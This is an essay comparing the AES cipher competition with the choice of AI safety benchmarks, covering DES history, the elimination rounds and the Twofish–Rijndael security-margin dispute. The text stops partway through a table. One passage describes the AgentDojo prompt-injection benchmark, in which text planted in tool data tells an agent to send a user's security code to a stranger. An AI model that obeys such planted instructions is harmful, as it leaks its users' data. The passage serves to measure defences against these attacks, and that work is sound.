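# The AES competition as a model for choosing AI safety benchmarks, and why Twofish lost

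## What was the AES competition, and what is an AI safety benchmark?

The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) is the encryption method that the US government adopted in 2001 for its sensitive but unclassified data. Wi-Fi networks, internet connections and disk encryption around the world now use it too. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce, chose it through an open competition. Between 1997 and 2000, anyone could submit a design or try to break other people's. NIST then picked Rijndael, a Belgian cipher, and published its reasons. Standards bodies in the United States and Europe have since used the same format to choose other cryptographic tools.

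An AI safety benchmark is a fixed set of test items and scoring rules meant to measure a safety-relevant property of an AI system, such as whether it refuses to help with a crime or whether a stranger's email can trick it into leaking its user's data. Researchers have published hundreds of them, and developers and evaluators largely decide for themselves which ones to run.

### Block ciphers and the cost of breaking them

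A block cipher is an algorithm that uses a secret key, which is a string of bits, to turn a fixed-size block of readable data (the plaintext) into scrambled data (the ciphertext). It can restore the plaintext with the same key. If the cipher is published, secrecy depends entirely on the key, because the attacker knows everything else.

An attacker can always try one key after another until readable text comes out, which is called exhaustive search or brute force. A key of *n* bits has 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible values, so each added bit doubles the work. A 56-bit key allows about 7.2 × 10<sup>16</sup> possibilities and a 128-bit key about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>. Cryptanalysis is the search for faster attacks. Cryptographers consider a cipher broken once someone describes an attack that takes less work than trying every key, even if that work is still far beyond any real computer.

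Most block ciphers get their strength from repetition. *Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues, 2001) explains that the five ciphers in the last stage of the competition each run a single transformation many times over the block. Each repetition is a round, and each round mixes in its own subkey, which the cipher derives from the user's key. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), which AES replaced, is a simple example. *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994) describes how DES splits a 64-bit block into two halves. In each of 16 rounds, DES combines one half with 48 bits of the key, sends the result through eight small lookup tables called S-boxes, and adds the output bit by bit to the other half. Adding rounds usually makes a cipher more secure but slower.

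Cryptanalysts can also report partial success by first attacking a version of a cipher with fewer rounds. Biham and Shamir did this around 1990 in *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*. Their method encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and follows how the difference spreads from round to round, which gradually reveals bits of the key. It broke DES with up to eight rounds in a few minutes on a personal computer, and with up to 15 rounds faster than exhaustive search. They later extended it to all 16 rounds, using about 2<sup>47</sup> chosen messages, compared with the 2<sup>56</sup> trials of exhaustive search. Coppersmith, who had helped to design DES, objected that the two numbers are not directly comparable, because the attacker has to get every one of those messages encrypted by a machine that holds the secret key, whereas anyone can try keys on their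 own hardware. So even in cryptography, comparing an attack with exhaustive search takes some judgement, though nobody disputed what this attack did.

### Why DES needed a successor, and why people distrusted it

By the late 1990s, brute force was enough to break DES. *Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard* (Smid, 2021), written by the NIST official responsible for the AES project, lists the first known recoveries of a DES key by this method. In 1997 thousands of volunteered computers took 96 days. In 1998 a purpose-built machine called Deep Crack took 56 hours, and early in 1999 Deep Crack and a network of other computers took half as long. *The AES Project* (Berson, 2020) puts the cost of Deep Crack at less than $250,000.

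The quick repair was Triple DES, which runs DES three times with two or three keys. It made the key long enough again, but encryption took about three times as long and the block stayed at 64 bits. Smid notes that this block size was beginning to be vulnerable to certain attacks. Coppersmith had already observed that under triple encryption, the number of possible blocks, rather than the key, limits security.

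The distrust dated back to DES, which came out of two public calls by the National Bureau of Standards, as NIST was then named. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's staff report *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978), the first call, in May 1973, drew few responses, so the Bureau issued another in August 1974. IBM submitted a cipher, and the Bureau judged it the best of the submissions after consulting the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-making and code-breaking agency. Berson remembers IBM's cipher as the only candidate, and the government did present the public with only one design to accept or reject.

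Outsiders were uneasy about what they learned of that design. NSA had convinced IBM that a shorter key was sufficient. IBM would not disclose all of its design criteria, explaining that NSA had asked it not to discuss some of the test results. Critics suspected a trapdoor, a hidden weakness that only NSA could exploit. The committee's staff found that NSA had not tampered with the algorithm, but the criteria stayed unpublished.

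Coppersmith explained in 1994 why the design criteria had been kept secret. The IBM team had known about differential cryptanalysis since 1974, well over a decade before Biham and Shamir published it, and had designed the S-boxes to resist it. Publishing the criteria would have revealed the technique to other countries. As far as anyone has shown, the suspicion of a trapdoor was wrong, but for seventeen years the only people who could vouch for the S-boxes were those suspected of planting one.

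The complaint about the key was better founded, though the predicted attack came late. At a workshop in 1976, one scientist argued that by 1990 a $72 million machine could try every DES key within a day. Deep Crack came in 1998 and needed more than two days, but it cost a tiny fraction of that price. DES lasted about twenty years, longer than the five to ten that most of the scientists consulted by the Senate staff had vouched for.

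The government's experience with SKIPJACK settled how AES would be chosen. SKIPJACK, announced in 1993, was a classified cipher built into a chip, with a system that let government agents with a court order recover the plaintext. Five outside experts examined the cipher in private and found no significant risk of a shortcut attack. Smid recalls that few people changed their minds, and in 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze found a security failure in the key-recovery system around the cipher. Smid concluded that a cipher the government had designed, evaluated and proposed by itself would struggle to win acceptance, however good it was.

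NIST announced on 2 January 1997 that it would develop a successor to DES, and on 12 September 1997 it called for candidates with a 128-bit block and keys of 128, 192 and 256 bits. Fifteen ciphers entered the competition in August 1998, and a year later NIST cut them to five finalists: MARS, RC6, Rijndael, Serpent and Twofish. It chose Rijndael on 2 October 2000 and issued the final standard at the end of 2001. Berson writes that cryptographers were surprised that two young Belgians had won, but not suspicious, because they had watched the whole process.

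### The parts of a safety benchmark

A benchmark has test items, a model that attempts them, a rule for scoring the attempts, and a claim based on the score. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) illustrates these parts with GSM8K, a test of language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. The items are grade-school mathematics word problems, the scoring rule checks whether the model's answer exactly matches the correct one, and the claim concerns "multi-step mathematical reasoning". *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, defines a test item as an individual question or problem. In a safety benchmark, an item may also be a whole scenario.

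AgentDojo (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a good example of that kind, and it won an award from SafeBench, a prize competition for safety benchmarks. It measures how well AI agents withstand prompt injection. An agent is a language model that can use tools such as email, a calendar or a bank account. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in what those tools return, in the hope that the agent will obey them as if they came from its user. Agents are vulnerable because a language model receives everything as text and has no formal way to tell instructions from data.

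Each security test in AgentDojo pairs something the user wants with something an attacker wants. The user might ask how many appointments there are today, while text planted in the data that the agent reads tells it to send the user's Facebook security code to a stranger. There are four simulated settings, and within each one the benchmark combines every user task with every attacker's task:

| Setting | User tasks | Attacker's tasks | Security tests |
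|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (messages, web pages) | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| All | 97 | 27 | 629 |

After each run, a short program checks the simulated mailbox or bank account to see whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it completed the attacker's. Some other benchmarks use a second language model for this. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided that because an injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack the model judging it.

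The benchmark produces three figures: the share of user tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks it, the share of security tests in which it completes the user's task correctly despite the attack, and the share in which the attacker succeeds. One figure alone would mislead, because an agent can look secure only because it is incapable. In the original experiments, more capable models tended to be easier to attack, and Debenedetti and colleagues suggest this was because weak models often failed at the attacker's task even after falling for the injection. The benchmark is still in use. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) reports running it on 13 models from six providers.

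Suppose a model does well, and its developer announces that it resists prompt injection. That claim covers every inbox and every attacker, but the evidence for it comes from 27 attacker goals in four simulated settings. Construct validity is how well a test measures the property people say it measures, and so how well its score supports such a claim. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 53.4% of the articles describing them presented any evidence of construct validity. Where the articles defined the property they were measuring, 47.8% of the definitions were contested; "harmlessness" is one example. It is hard to show that a test measures harmlessness while researchers disagree about what harmlessness is.

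A score can also be misleading because of contamination, which is the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. *Validity*, a textbook chapter from Stanford, gives the example of a coding benchmark with items copied from a popular tutorial site. The scores and rankings barely change between runs, but the top models are the ones that trained on the site, so the benchmark measures how well they memorised it.

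Safety adds difficulties of its own. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026), a review of 210 safety benchmarks, points out that a more capable model may be more dangerous. GPT-5 does better than GPT-2 on nearly any ordinary test, and could help with weapon designs that GPT-2 could never produce. The review also found that 79% of the benchmarks rely mainly or wholly on pass/fail rates, which leave out how bad a failure is and how often the situation arises. For example, Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxicity. These scores look nearly equal, but requests involving hate or toxicity were almost three times as common in a sample of real conversations. Adjusting for that, the paper estimates that they get through about six times as often.

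### What it would mean to choose one

A shared benchmark is one that many developers and evaluators agree to use, so that their results can be compared. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 40 agent safety benchmarks that research groups had developed since 2023, largely independently of each other. It compares how four of them rank twelve models, using Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for perfect agreement. W was 0.10, and random rankings would agree at least that well 94% of the time. Without a shared benchmark, a developer could therefore look safe or unsafe depending on which benchmark it reported.

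This is weaker evidence against the benchmarks themselves than it may appear. The four tests covered three kinds of risk, and a model can be good at refusing to help criminals but bad at spotting planted instructions. If safety is several properties, a single shared benchmark would hide the disagreement without resolving it, and it would make more sense to share one benchmark for each property.

To share a benchmark and get comparable results, laboratories would also have to agree on the attacks, tools, prompts and scoring, as well as the items. Debenedetti and colleagues designed AgentDojo so that researchers could keep adding attacks, reasoning that a defence can easily stop any one fixed attack and still be weak. Two laboratories could therefore both report AgentDojo results but have used different attacks.

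For now, official bodies offer advice on how to choose benchmarks. The International Network, made up of nine countries and the European Union, tells evaluators to survey the public benchmarks, write down what each one claims to measure, inspect the items where possible and consider the risk of contamination. In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation released *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a request for comments on draft guidance, which describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". The guidance is voluntary and covers how to select, run and report benchmarks.

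NIST, which ran the AES competition, now works on AI benchmarks, so the competition is an obvious place to look for a method. But a benchmark differs from a cipher because people use it to judge other systems. Cryptographers could attack Rijndael or Twofish directly and compare their progress with the work needed to try every key, and publishing the designs did not weaken the ciphers. A benchmark has no key to search for, and its published items can end up in the training data of the models it is supposed to test. Its flaws may also lie in what people conclude from the score. These differences leave open which parts of the AES process would still work for choosing benchmarks.

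## How did the competition get from fifteen ciphers to one?

NIST spent more than eight months of 1997 deciding what it wanted before considering any ciphers. The competition then ran in two rounds. In both, outsiders attacked the ciphers, while NIST collected their results, ran its own tests of speed and randomness, and made the decisions.

### Criteria before candidates

NIST published draft requirements and criteria on 2 January in *Announcing Development of a Federal Information Processing Standard for Advanced Encryption Standard* (1997), asked for comments by 2 April, and told designers not to submit anything yet. The draft required the new cipher to be public, use one key for encryption and decryption, run in hardware and software, and allow for longer keys as needed. NIST listed seven factors for comparing candidates, including security, speed, memory use and simplicity, and asked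 the public how much each should count.

NIST received more than thirty sets of comments from government agencies, companies, academics and individuals, according to Roback and Dworkin's *First Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) Candidate Conference* (1999). It discussed them at a public workshop on 15 April and issued its formal call, *Announcing Request for Candidate Algorithm Nominations for the Advanced Encryption Standard* (1997), on 12 September.

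The call replaced the draft's open-ended key length with three fixed sizes, 128, 192 and 256 bits, each with a 128-bit block. Smid recalls that NIST did not want another dispute like the one over the DES key, so it looked for sizes that nobody would call too small or wastefully large. The draft had also allowed a patented cipher, on terms that fitted the patent policy of the American National Standards Institute. The call instead required royalty-free use worldwide, because future users had asked for it and the workshop had persuaded NIST that enough designers would agree. In response to the comments, NIST also allowed more time for designing and reviewing the ciphers.

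NIST now ranked the seven factors in three groups. Security came first, and NIST would judge it by comparing candidates at the same key and block size, checking whether their output looked random, assessing the soundness of the mathematics, and considering any attack that showed a cipher to be weaker than its designers claimed. Cost came second and covered licensing, speed and memory. The characteristics of the algorithm, such as its simplicity and how well it adapted to different uses, came third. Nechvatal and colleagues explain in their final report that the issues overlapped so much in practice that NIST treated the second and third groups as one, below security.

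Edward Roback of NIST said that publishing the criteria with the call would tell designers which qualities mattered and keep anyone from later suspecting NIST of bending the criteria to suit a favourite. The second reason was very important after DES and SKIPJACK. NIST wanted a cipher at least as strong as Triple DES and much more efficient, but it did not say how to weigh speed against security, or whether performance on a desktop computer mattered more than on a smart card. The participants argued about both questions for the next three years.

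### What a designer had to send in

Designers had until 15 June 1998 to submit a complete specification of their cipher, with estimates of its speed on a standard PC and on the small 8-bit processors found in cheap smart cards. They also had to supply sample inputs with the correct outputs, so that other people could check their own versions of the cipher. Each team had to program its cipher three times, once in C for clarity, and then in C and in Java for speed.

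For each key size, the designers had to state how much work they expected an attack to take. They had to analyse the cipher against known attacks and disclose every weakness they knew of, such as equivalent keys, which are different keys that encrypt in the same way. NIST strongly encouraged them to explain all their design choices, including how they had generated the numbers in their tables, and asked for mathematical reasons to believe that the cipher had no trapdoor. IBM had withheld such explanations for DES.

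The stated strength gave attackers a specific claim to refute. Any attack that took less work than the designers had claimed would count against the cipher, although NIST said it would consider how practical the attack was.

Designers had to list any patents and patent applications that might cover their cipher, and the patent owners had to promise free licences if NIST chose the cipher. Designers also had to accept that the government would not pay them, that they could not withdraw after the deadline, and that the government might modify the cipher. NIST refused classified or proprietary submissions. It offered to check any package that arrived two months early and tell the sender what was missing.

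NIST received twenty-one submission packages and checked that each had complete legal papers, answered every requirement, and included code that produced the right outputs for the sample inputs. Fifteen passed. NIST had done no cryptanalysis and did not plan to do any, so acceptance was no indication of a cipher's strength, as Smid told the first conference.

### Why people took part without prize money

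The entrants did a lot of work without pay, and NIST asked other people to attack their ciphers without pay too. Smid explains that NIST's team had no money for outside research. He thought that if it had, the money would probably have gone to a single company, leaving everyone else out. With a contest, NIST could offer the winner the honour of having designed a US government standard.

Berson says the designers were motivated by "the fun of the chase" and by the indirect benefits of winning an international competition, both for themselves and for their employers. The Rijndael team did benefit from winning. Its members advanced in their academic careers, won further honours, some of which came with money, and became principals in security companies. No team could count on that in 1998, when it was competing against fourteen other ciphers.

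The benefits depended on a community whose good opinion was worth having. The International Association for Cryptologic Research, the field's professional body, had existed since 1982, and its three annual conferences typically drew 300 to 500 people each. Berson writes that almost every author of a candidate and the main NIST staff were members and regularly attended these conferences. He is a former president of the association and may overstate its role, but Smid, writing from NIST's side, also cites the growth of academic cryptography as a reason for trying an open process. There had been few cryptographers outside government in the 1970s, and many of those who later judged the AES candidates had learned the field by attacking DES.

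NIST could draw on an existing field of cryptographers, who already had journals, conferences and a shared definition of a successful attack. Finding such an attack on a well-known cipher had long been a way to build a reputation. NIST added a deadline, a common set of targets and an email forum.

### Round 1: fifteen ciphers become five

The fifteen candidates came from twelve countries. NIST presented them on 20 August 1998 at a conference in Ventura, California, where about 200 people heard the teams explain their designs and take questions. Anyone could get the documentation free on a CD. A second CD held the program code, which US export law barred NIST from sending outside the United States and Canada without a licence, although ten of the fifteen ciphers came from abroad.

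Attendees broke MAGENTA, Deutsche Telekom's cipher, on the first day of the conference. Most of the other designs had circulated beforehand, but attendees first saw this one when Michael Jacobson presented it. Berson remembers that Richard Schroeppel, who designed a rival candidate called HPC, broke it from the audience during the talk. Roback and Dworkin wrote soon afterward that several attendees attacked it after the talk. *Cryptanalysis of Magenta* (Biham, Biryukov and colleagues, 1998), the written attack, has six authors, and Schroeppel is not one of them. According to Schneier (1998), in *Twofish News*, they wrote it at the conference within hours of the presentation. Both accounts may be right, if Schroeppel spotted the flaw during the talk and the others worked out the details afterward.

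The flaw was in how the cipher used its key. With a 128-bit key, MAGENTA has six rounds. It cuts the key into two 64-bit halves and uses the first half in rounds 1, 2, 5 and 6, and the second half only in rounds 3 and 4. An attacker can therefore ignore the second half and guess the first:

1. For each guess, the attacker calculates forwards through rounds 1 and 2 and backwards through rounds 6 and 5. Only the two middle rounds remain unknown.
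2. The attacker picks two messages that, if the guess is right, will feed the same value into the scrambling function of round 3.
3. The same input under the same key must give the same output. The attacker works out that output for both messages, and if the two differ, the guess was wrong.

Only a few wrong guesses pass this test, and one more trial encryption rules them out. The attack takes about 2<sup>64</sup> steps instead of 2<sup>128</sup>, and also needs about 2<sup>64</sup> messages of the attacker's choosing. A second version by Biham and colleagues needs only 2<sup>33</sup> messages, which the attacker does not have to choose, but takes 2<sup>97</sup> steps. Neither was practical in 1998, but a two-page argument was enough to show that Deutsche Telekom's 128-bit cipher did not provide 128 bits of security.

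Researchers had already found attacks on other candidates. Vincent Rijmen and Lars Knudsen's attack on the Australian cipher LOKI97 is dated 15 June, the day submissions closed. An attack on the Costa Rican cipher FROG appeared three days before the conference, and one on the Canadian cipher DEAL is dated the opening day. The presenters of all three ciphers had to discuss the attacks in their own talks. Later in the round, analysts also found a weakness in HPC: one in every 256 of its 128-bit keys had about a billion equivalent keys.

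Many of the attackers were also competitors. The three people who attacked FROG were all on the Twofish team. Rijmen was one of Rijndael's two designers, and Knudsen worked on both Serpent and DEAL. Four of the six people who wrote up the attack on MAGENTA came from the Serpent and Twofish teams. Rivals have an obvious interest in finding flaws, but this does little harm in cryptanalysis because anyone can check whether an attack works. NIST verified the attacks on MAGENTA and LOKI97 and the equivalent keys in HPC.

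Rivals' claims about speed were harder to check, as became clear at the second conference, in Rome in March 1999. Dworkin (1999) reports in *Second Advanced Encryption Standard Candidate Conference* that Berson opened the first session by advising the audience to consider who had produced the figures and what agenda they might have. The team behind the French candidate DFC reported tests on a 64-bit Alpha processor, on which DFC was the fastest, and called the ordinary PC processor in NIST's tests outdated. Eli Biham, a designer of the slow but conservatively designed Serpent, proposed comparing all the ciphers as if each had two rounds more than the minimum needed for security. Serpent came second by that measure. When asked why he had used timings that seemed to favour Serpent, Biham answered that they came from his own computer and that others were welcome to repeat the comparison with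 other timings.

None of this was necessarily dishonest. Bernstein (2024), in *Cryptographic competitions*, admits that he has an incentive to exaggerate how much speed matters because he writes fast cryptographic software. The remedy in Rome was several sets of measurements. NIST had timed the designers' own code, the programmer Brian Gladman had written and timed his own version of every candidate, and the Twofish team had combined several sources. Their figures differed in places, but all three found the same five ciphers fastest: CRYPTON, MARS, RC6, Rijndael and Twofish.

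NIST allowed no changes to the ciphers during Round 1, so that the designs would stay fixed while reviewers analyzed them. Designers could propose small changes before Round 2. Four teams did, and NIST accepted only IBM's change to MARS, which was meant to save memory. CRYPTON's designers wanted to repair a weakness in how it derived its subkeys, but they also changed its lookup tables, and NIST decided that this would invalidate too much of the existing analysis. NIST found that HPC and SAFER+ would not have advanced even with their proposed repairs. It also counted the need for a security repair against a cipher, because one weakness might indicate others.

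The comment period closed on 15 April 1999. NIST's review team met several times over two months and then published its reasons for keeping or dropping each cipher, in *Status Report on the First Round of the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard* (Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues, 1999). The main ones were these:

| Cipher | Submitted from | NIST's decision and main reasons |
|---|---|---|
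| DEAL | Canada | Out: doubts about its security; very slow |
| FROG | Costa Rica | Out: some keys open to attack; slow |
| HPC | United States | Out: huge numbers of equivalent keys; slow on most machines |
| LOKI97 | Australia | Out: attack using about 2<sup>56</sup> messages; slow |
| MAGENTA | Germany | Out: attack using about 2<sup>64</sup> messages; among the slowest |
| CAST-256 | Canada | Out: no known flaw, but needs more memory than Serpent |
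| SAFER+ | United States | Out: very slow, with a smaller security margin than Serpent |
| CRYPTON | South Korea | Out: slower than Rijndael and Twofish, with a smaller margin |
| E2 | Japan | Out: slower than Rijndael and Twofish, with a smaller margin; needs a lot of memory |
| DFC | France | Out: small margin; fast only on 64-bit machines |
| MARS | United States | In: large margin and good speed, despite a complicated design |
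| RC6 | United States | In: simple and very fast on suitable machines, despite a small margin |
| Rijndael | Belgium | In: fast everywhere, with no significant disadvantage |
| Serpent | UK, Israel, Norway | In: very strong on security, though slow |
| Twofish | United States | In: large margin and fast, with some concern about complexity |

The first cut removed the five ciphers at the top of the table on security grounds. The decision was easy because these five were also among the slowest candidates, so NIST did not have to trade speed for security.

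NIST eliminated the next five by comparing ciphers of the same type. CAST-256 and SAFER+ put safety ahead of speed, as Serpent did, and Serpent looked better than either. CRYPTON and E2 resembled Rijndael and Twofish but ranked below both. A cipher could therefore be eliminated even if no one had found anything wrong with it, as CAST-256 was. Nechvatal and colleagues noted that dropping a cipher was not necessarily a judgement on its quality.

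DFC's designers had proved mathematically that it resisted certain kinds of attack. Other cryptographers then attacked versions with fewer rounds, using methods the proof did not cover, and the designers conceded that "provable security is not a panacea outside its domain of applicability". NIST could not settle how much the proof was worth, and dropped DFC mainly for its small security margin and poor speed on ordinary machines.

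### Round 2: more analysis of fewer ciphers

NIST had said from the start that it would keep no more than five finalists, so that cryptanalysts would concentrate on them. The volume of analysis did go up:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ciphers under review | 15 | 5 |
| Review period | August 1998 to April 1999 | August 1999 to May 2000 |
| Papers submitted to the conference | 28 | 37 |
| Papers in its formal programme | 21 | 24 |
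| Sets of public comments | 56 | 136 |

Several weeks before each conference, NIST put all the papers on its website, including those it had not picked for the programme. It also posted the comments. When it invited papers for the second conference, NIST (1998) warned that they would automatically enter the public record. Everyone outside NIST could therefore read the same evidence as the selection team, and design teams could answer criticism of their ciphers before NIST decided.

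In Round 1, NIST tested the ciphers mostly in software and with 128-bit keys. Round 2 also covered longer keys and the ciphers' performance in hardware, about which little was known when NIST chose the finalists.

Cryptanalysts built on one another's work, even when they were rivals. The call required designers to publish the best attacks they knew on their own ciphers, and Rijndael's designers described one that worked on versions with up to six rounds, out of at least ten in the full cipher. Other researchers extended it to seven rounds and then to eight, although some of the extended attacks needed the encryptions of almost every possible plaintext block.

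By the time comments closed on 15 May 2000, nobody had reported an attack on the full version of any finalist. This made NIST's choice harder. Attacks had removed a third of the field in Round 1, but all five finalists met the most important criterion, security, as far as anyone could tell. The only attacks were on weakened versions. Nechvatal and colleagues doubted that these attacks could be summarized in one measure of security, such as the safety factor, and used them only as a rough guide.

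### The decision, and why NIST refused to keep score

A small team of NIST's security staff made the choice. *NIST goes public to keep federal secrets* (Jackson, 2001) printed their names beneath a group photograph.

At one of its first meetings, the team considered a proposal to score every cipher on every criterion and combine the scores using fixed weights. This would have shown everyone exactly how much each factor counted. The team had already rejected the idea in Round 1 because some ciphers had attracted no comments on their security and others had been broken, so there was no sensible way to put them on one scale. That reason no longer applied in Round 2, since analysts had studied all five finalists.

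The team still decided against a scoring system. Many of the criteria were matters of judgement, so people would have disputed the scores. Participants had raised the idea several times, most recently at the third conference, in April 2000, but had never come close to agreeing on the weights. The team also worried that a scoring system drawn up without a long public discussion would look unfair. By then everyone knew each finalist's strengths and could have seen which cipher any set of weights would favour.

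An example from Rome supports the team's caution. Alan Folmsbee of Sun Microsystems had ranked the fifteen candidates by a weighted average of several criteria. Dworkin records Folmsbee's top five as RC6, MARS, SAFER+, Serpent and CRYPTON. The list left out both Rijndael and Twofish, which NIST found to be excellent on almost every count. The ranking depended on Folmsbee's choice of criteria, which included a quantity he had invented.

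NIST could have published weights for comment in 1997 with the rest of its draft criteria, before anyone knew who would gain from them. But it would have had to choose them before it knew what the analysis would find. Analysts showed only during the competition how easily an attacker could read keys out of a smart card by measuring its power use, and that some ciphers were harder to protect against this than others.

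The team therefore looked at the evidence on each cipher and made an overall judgement, with security foremost. Before comparing the finalists, it decided to select one cipher, with no backup. It also decided to leave the number of rounds alone, although many commenters had asked for more, especially in RC6 and Rijndael. Extra rounds would have made the existing speed measurements obsolete, and it was not clear how some of the ciphers would work with more rounds. The commenters did not agree on how many rounds to add or to which ciphers, and the designers had not asked for any. The government had reserved the right to modify the winner, but it chose among the designs as submitted.

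An overall judgement also gives some criteria more weight than others, but nobody can see the weights. Nechvatal and colleagues therefore had to justify each of these preliminary decisions in the published report, including the decision not to score the ciphers. They listed the known attacks on reduced versions of each finalist, with the number of messages, the memory and the computing work each attack needed. They also set out measurements of speed and memory use on different kinds of machine, reviewed the patent position, described each cipher's strengths and weaknesses, compared the five finalists, and explained the choice of Rijndael. Where studies disagreed, they looked for the general trend, and they warned that NIST did not vouch for figures supplied by others.

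A reader who suspected favouritism could compare the report with the posted papers and comments, and see whether NIST had ignored an attack or misquoted a measurement. But the reader could not recalculate the result, because two people could accept every fact in the report and still prefer different ciphers if, for example, one cared more about speed on a smart card and the other about safety against attacks not yet invented. NIST's choice was still formally a proposal, and NIST put the draft standard out for another round of public comment in February 2001 before issuing the final version.

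## Why did Twofish lose?

Nobody broke Twofish, and NIST judged its security margin to be larger than Rijndael's. NIST explained at length why it chose Rijndael, but it did not single out a reason for rejecting Twofish. The likely reasons involve how the two ciphers work, the dispute over Rijndael's security margin, and the qualities NIST compared after deciding that all five finalists were secure enough.

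### Two different designs

Bruce Schneier and five colleagues from two companies and two American universities designed Twofish. *The Twofish Encryption Algorithm* (Schneier, 1998) described it as fast, flexible and conservative, with no radical new security ideas, and free of royalties and licence fees.

Twofish has the same basic structure as DES, called a Feistel network, in which each round uses one half of the block to change the other and the halves then swap places. Over 16 rounds, each half changes eight times. A round has these steps:

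1. Twofish treats one half of the block as two words of four bytes each, and replaces every byte using S-boxes.
2. It mixes the four bytes within each word, so that a change to one byte affects all four.
3. It combines the two words by ordinary addition, and adds two subkeys.
4. It merges the results into the other half with XOR, which adds two strings bit by bit without carrying. It also moves the bits of that half along by one place, so that they no longer line up neatly in bytes.

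Twofish's S-boxes are unusual. In DES, the S-boxes are fixed, public tables, but Twofish makes four from the user's key, so an attacker without the key does not know the tables either. Making them takes time, and programmers can choose whether to do all the work in advance or some during encryption. Nechvatal and colleagues called this approach innovative in their final report for NIST. That fits badly with Schneier's description of a conservative cipher, although the Twofish team cited several earlier ciphers with the same feature.

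Joan Daemen, who worked for the company Proton World International, and Vincent Rijmen, of the Catholic University of Leuven, designed Rijndael. It arranges the 16 bytes of a block in a square grid and changes the whole grid in every round:

1. Rijndael replaces each byte using a single fixed S-box.
2. It shifts the rows of the grid sideways.
3. It mixes the bytes within each column. The last round leaves this step out.
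4. It combines the grid with a subkey, using XOR.

Rijndael has 10 rounds for a 128-bit key, 12 for a 192-bit key and 14 for a 256-bit key. Its S-box comes from a published mathematical formula, and the designers said that anyone who suspected a trapdoor in the S-box could use a different one.

Rijndael repeats a few simple operations on bytes, whereas Twofish mixes different kinds of arithmetic and uses lookup tables that depend on the key. Twofish also decrypts with almost the same steps it uses to encrypt, while Rijndael has to undo each step with a different operation.

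### The Twofish team's case

The Twofish team, now eight people, made its last appeal to NIST on 15 May 2000, the day the comment period closed. *The Twofish Team's Final Comments on AES Selection* (Schneier, Kelsey and colleagues, 2000) argued that Twofish offered the best trade-off between security and speed and should be the only standard.

They conceded that no theory could measure how secure a cipher is. The best anyone could say was that many clever people had tried to break it and failed. But attacks usually improve over the years, often by reaching more rounds of the same cipher, so the team compared how close the best published attacks had come to the full version of each finalist. They called their measure the safety factor:

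σ = *n* / *b*

Here *n* is the number of rounds in the full cipher and *b* is the largest number of rounds that anyone has broken. The safety factor is 1 for a broken cipher and 2 if the best attack reaches half the rounds. Biham's comparison in Rome had used much the same idea, as had comments by Knudsen, another of Serpent's designers.

| Cipher | Rounds (*n*) | Rounds broken (*b*) | Safety factor (σ) |
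|---|---|---|---|
| Serpent | 32 | 9 | 3.56 |
| Twofish | 16 | 6 | 2.67 |
| MARS | 32, of two kinds | depends on the weighting | 1.90 |
| Rijndael, 256-bit key | 14 | 9 | 1.56 |
| Rijndael, 192-bit key | 12 | 9 | 1.33 |
| RC6 | 20 | 17 | 1.18 |
| Rijndael, 128-bit key | 10 | 9 | 1.11 |

MARS was awkward to score because only half of its rounds use the key. Schneier and colleagues weighted the two kinds of round in the way they thought most favourable to MARS.

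Knudsen had recommended a safety factor of at least 2 for AES, and the team strongly agreed. Twofish and Serpent were comfortably above that, and MARS was close. The team asked NIST to raise RC6 from 20 rounds to 34 and Rijndael to at least 18, which would give both a safety factor of 2. Rijndael would need 24 rounds to match Twofish. The team wrote that without the extra rounds, RC6 and Rijndael "would pose unacceptable security risks".

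They also claimed that Twofish provided far more security for its speed than any other finalist. This claim relied on *A Performance Comparison of the Five AES Finalists* (Schneier and Whiting, 2000), which calculated how fast each cipher would be with only as many rounds as the best attack could break. In one set of timings on a 64-bit processor, from NIST's final report, Twofish takes 205 clock cycles to encrypt a block in 16 rounds, so the six rounds that could be broken would take about 77. Rijndael takes 168 cycles for ten rounds, so its nine breakable rounds would take about 151. Serpent's nine would take about 163. By this reckoning, Twofish completes the rounds that known attacks can break in about half the time that Rijndael or Serpent needs, and its remaining rounds add to its security margin.

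### Which attacks should count?

Schneier and colleagues calculated Rijndael's low score by dividing ten, the number of rounds in the version with a 128-bit key, by nine, the number of rounds broken. But the nine-round attack, from a paper by six of the eight people who signed the Twofish team's comments, applies to Rijndael with 256-bit keys. The attacker needs messages encrypted under the secret key and under 255 other keys related to it in a way the attacker chooses. The attack takes about 2<sup>224</sup> steps, far more than trying every 128-bit key would take.

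They knew this looked unfair. They explained that most published attacks were on 256-bit keys and that they had too little information to score the shorter keys separately, so for all five finalists they used the largest number of rounds broken at any key size. But they did have some of that information for Rijndael. The paper with the nine-round attack also contains a seven-round attack that works for 128-bit keys, which gives a safety factor of 10/7, or 1.43.

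Even that attack is hardly realistic, because the attacker needs the encryptions of nearly all 2<sup>128</sup> possible blocks. If we also leave out attacks that need related keys or nearly every block, the figures rise again:

| Rijndael key | Team's count | Only attacks on that key size | Also leaving out related-key and near-total-data attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 bits | 10/9 = 1.11 | 10/7 = 1.43 | 10/6 = 1.67 |
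| 192 bits | 12/9 = 1.33 | 12/7 = 1.71 | 12/7 = 1.71 |
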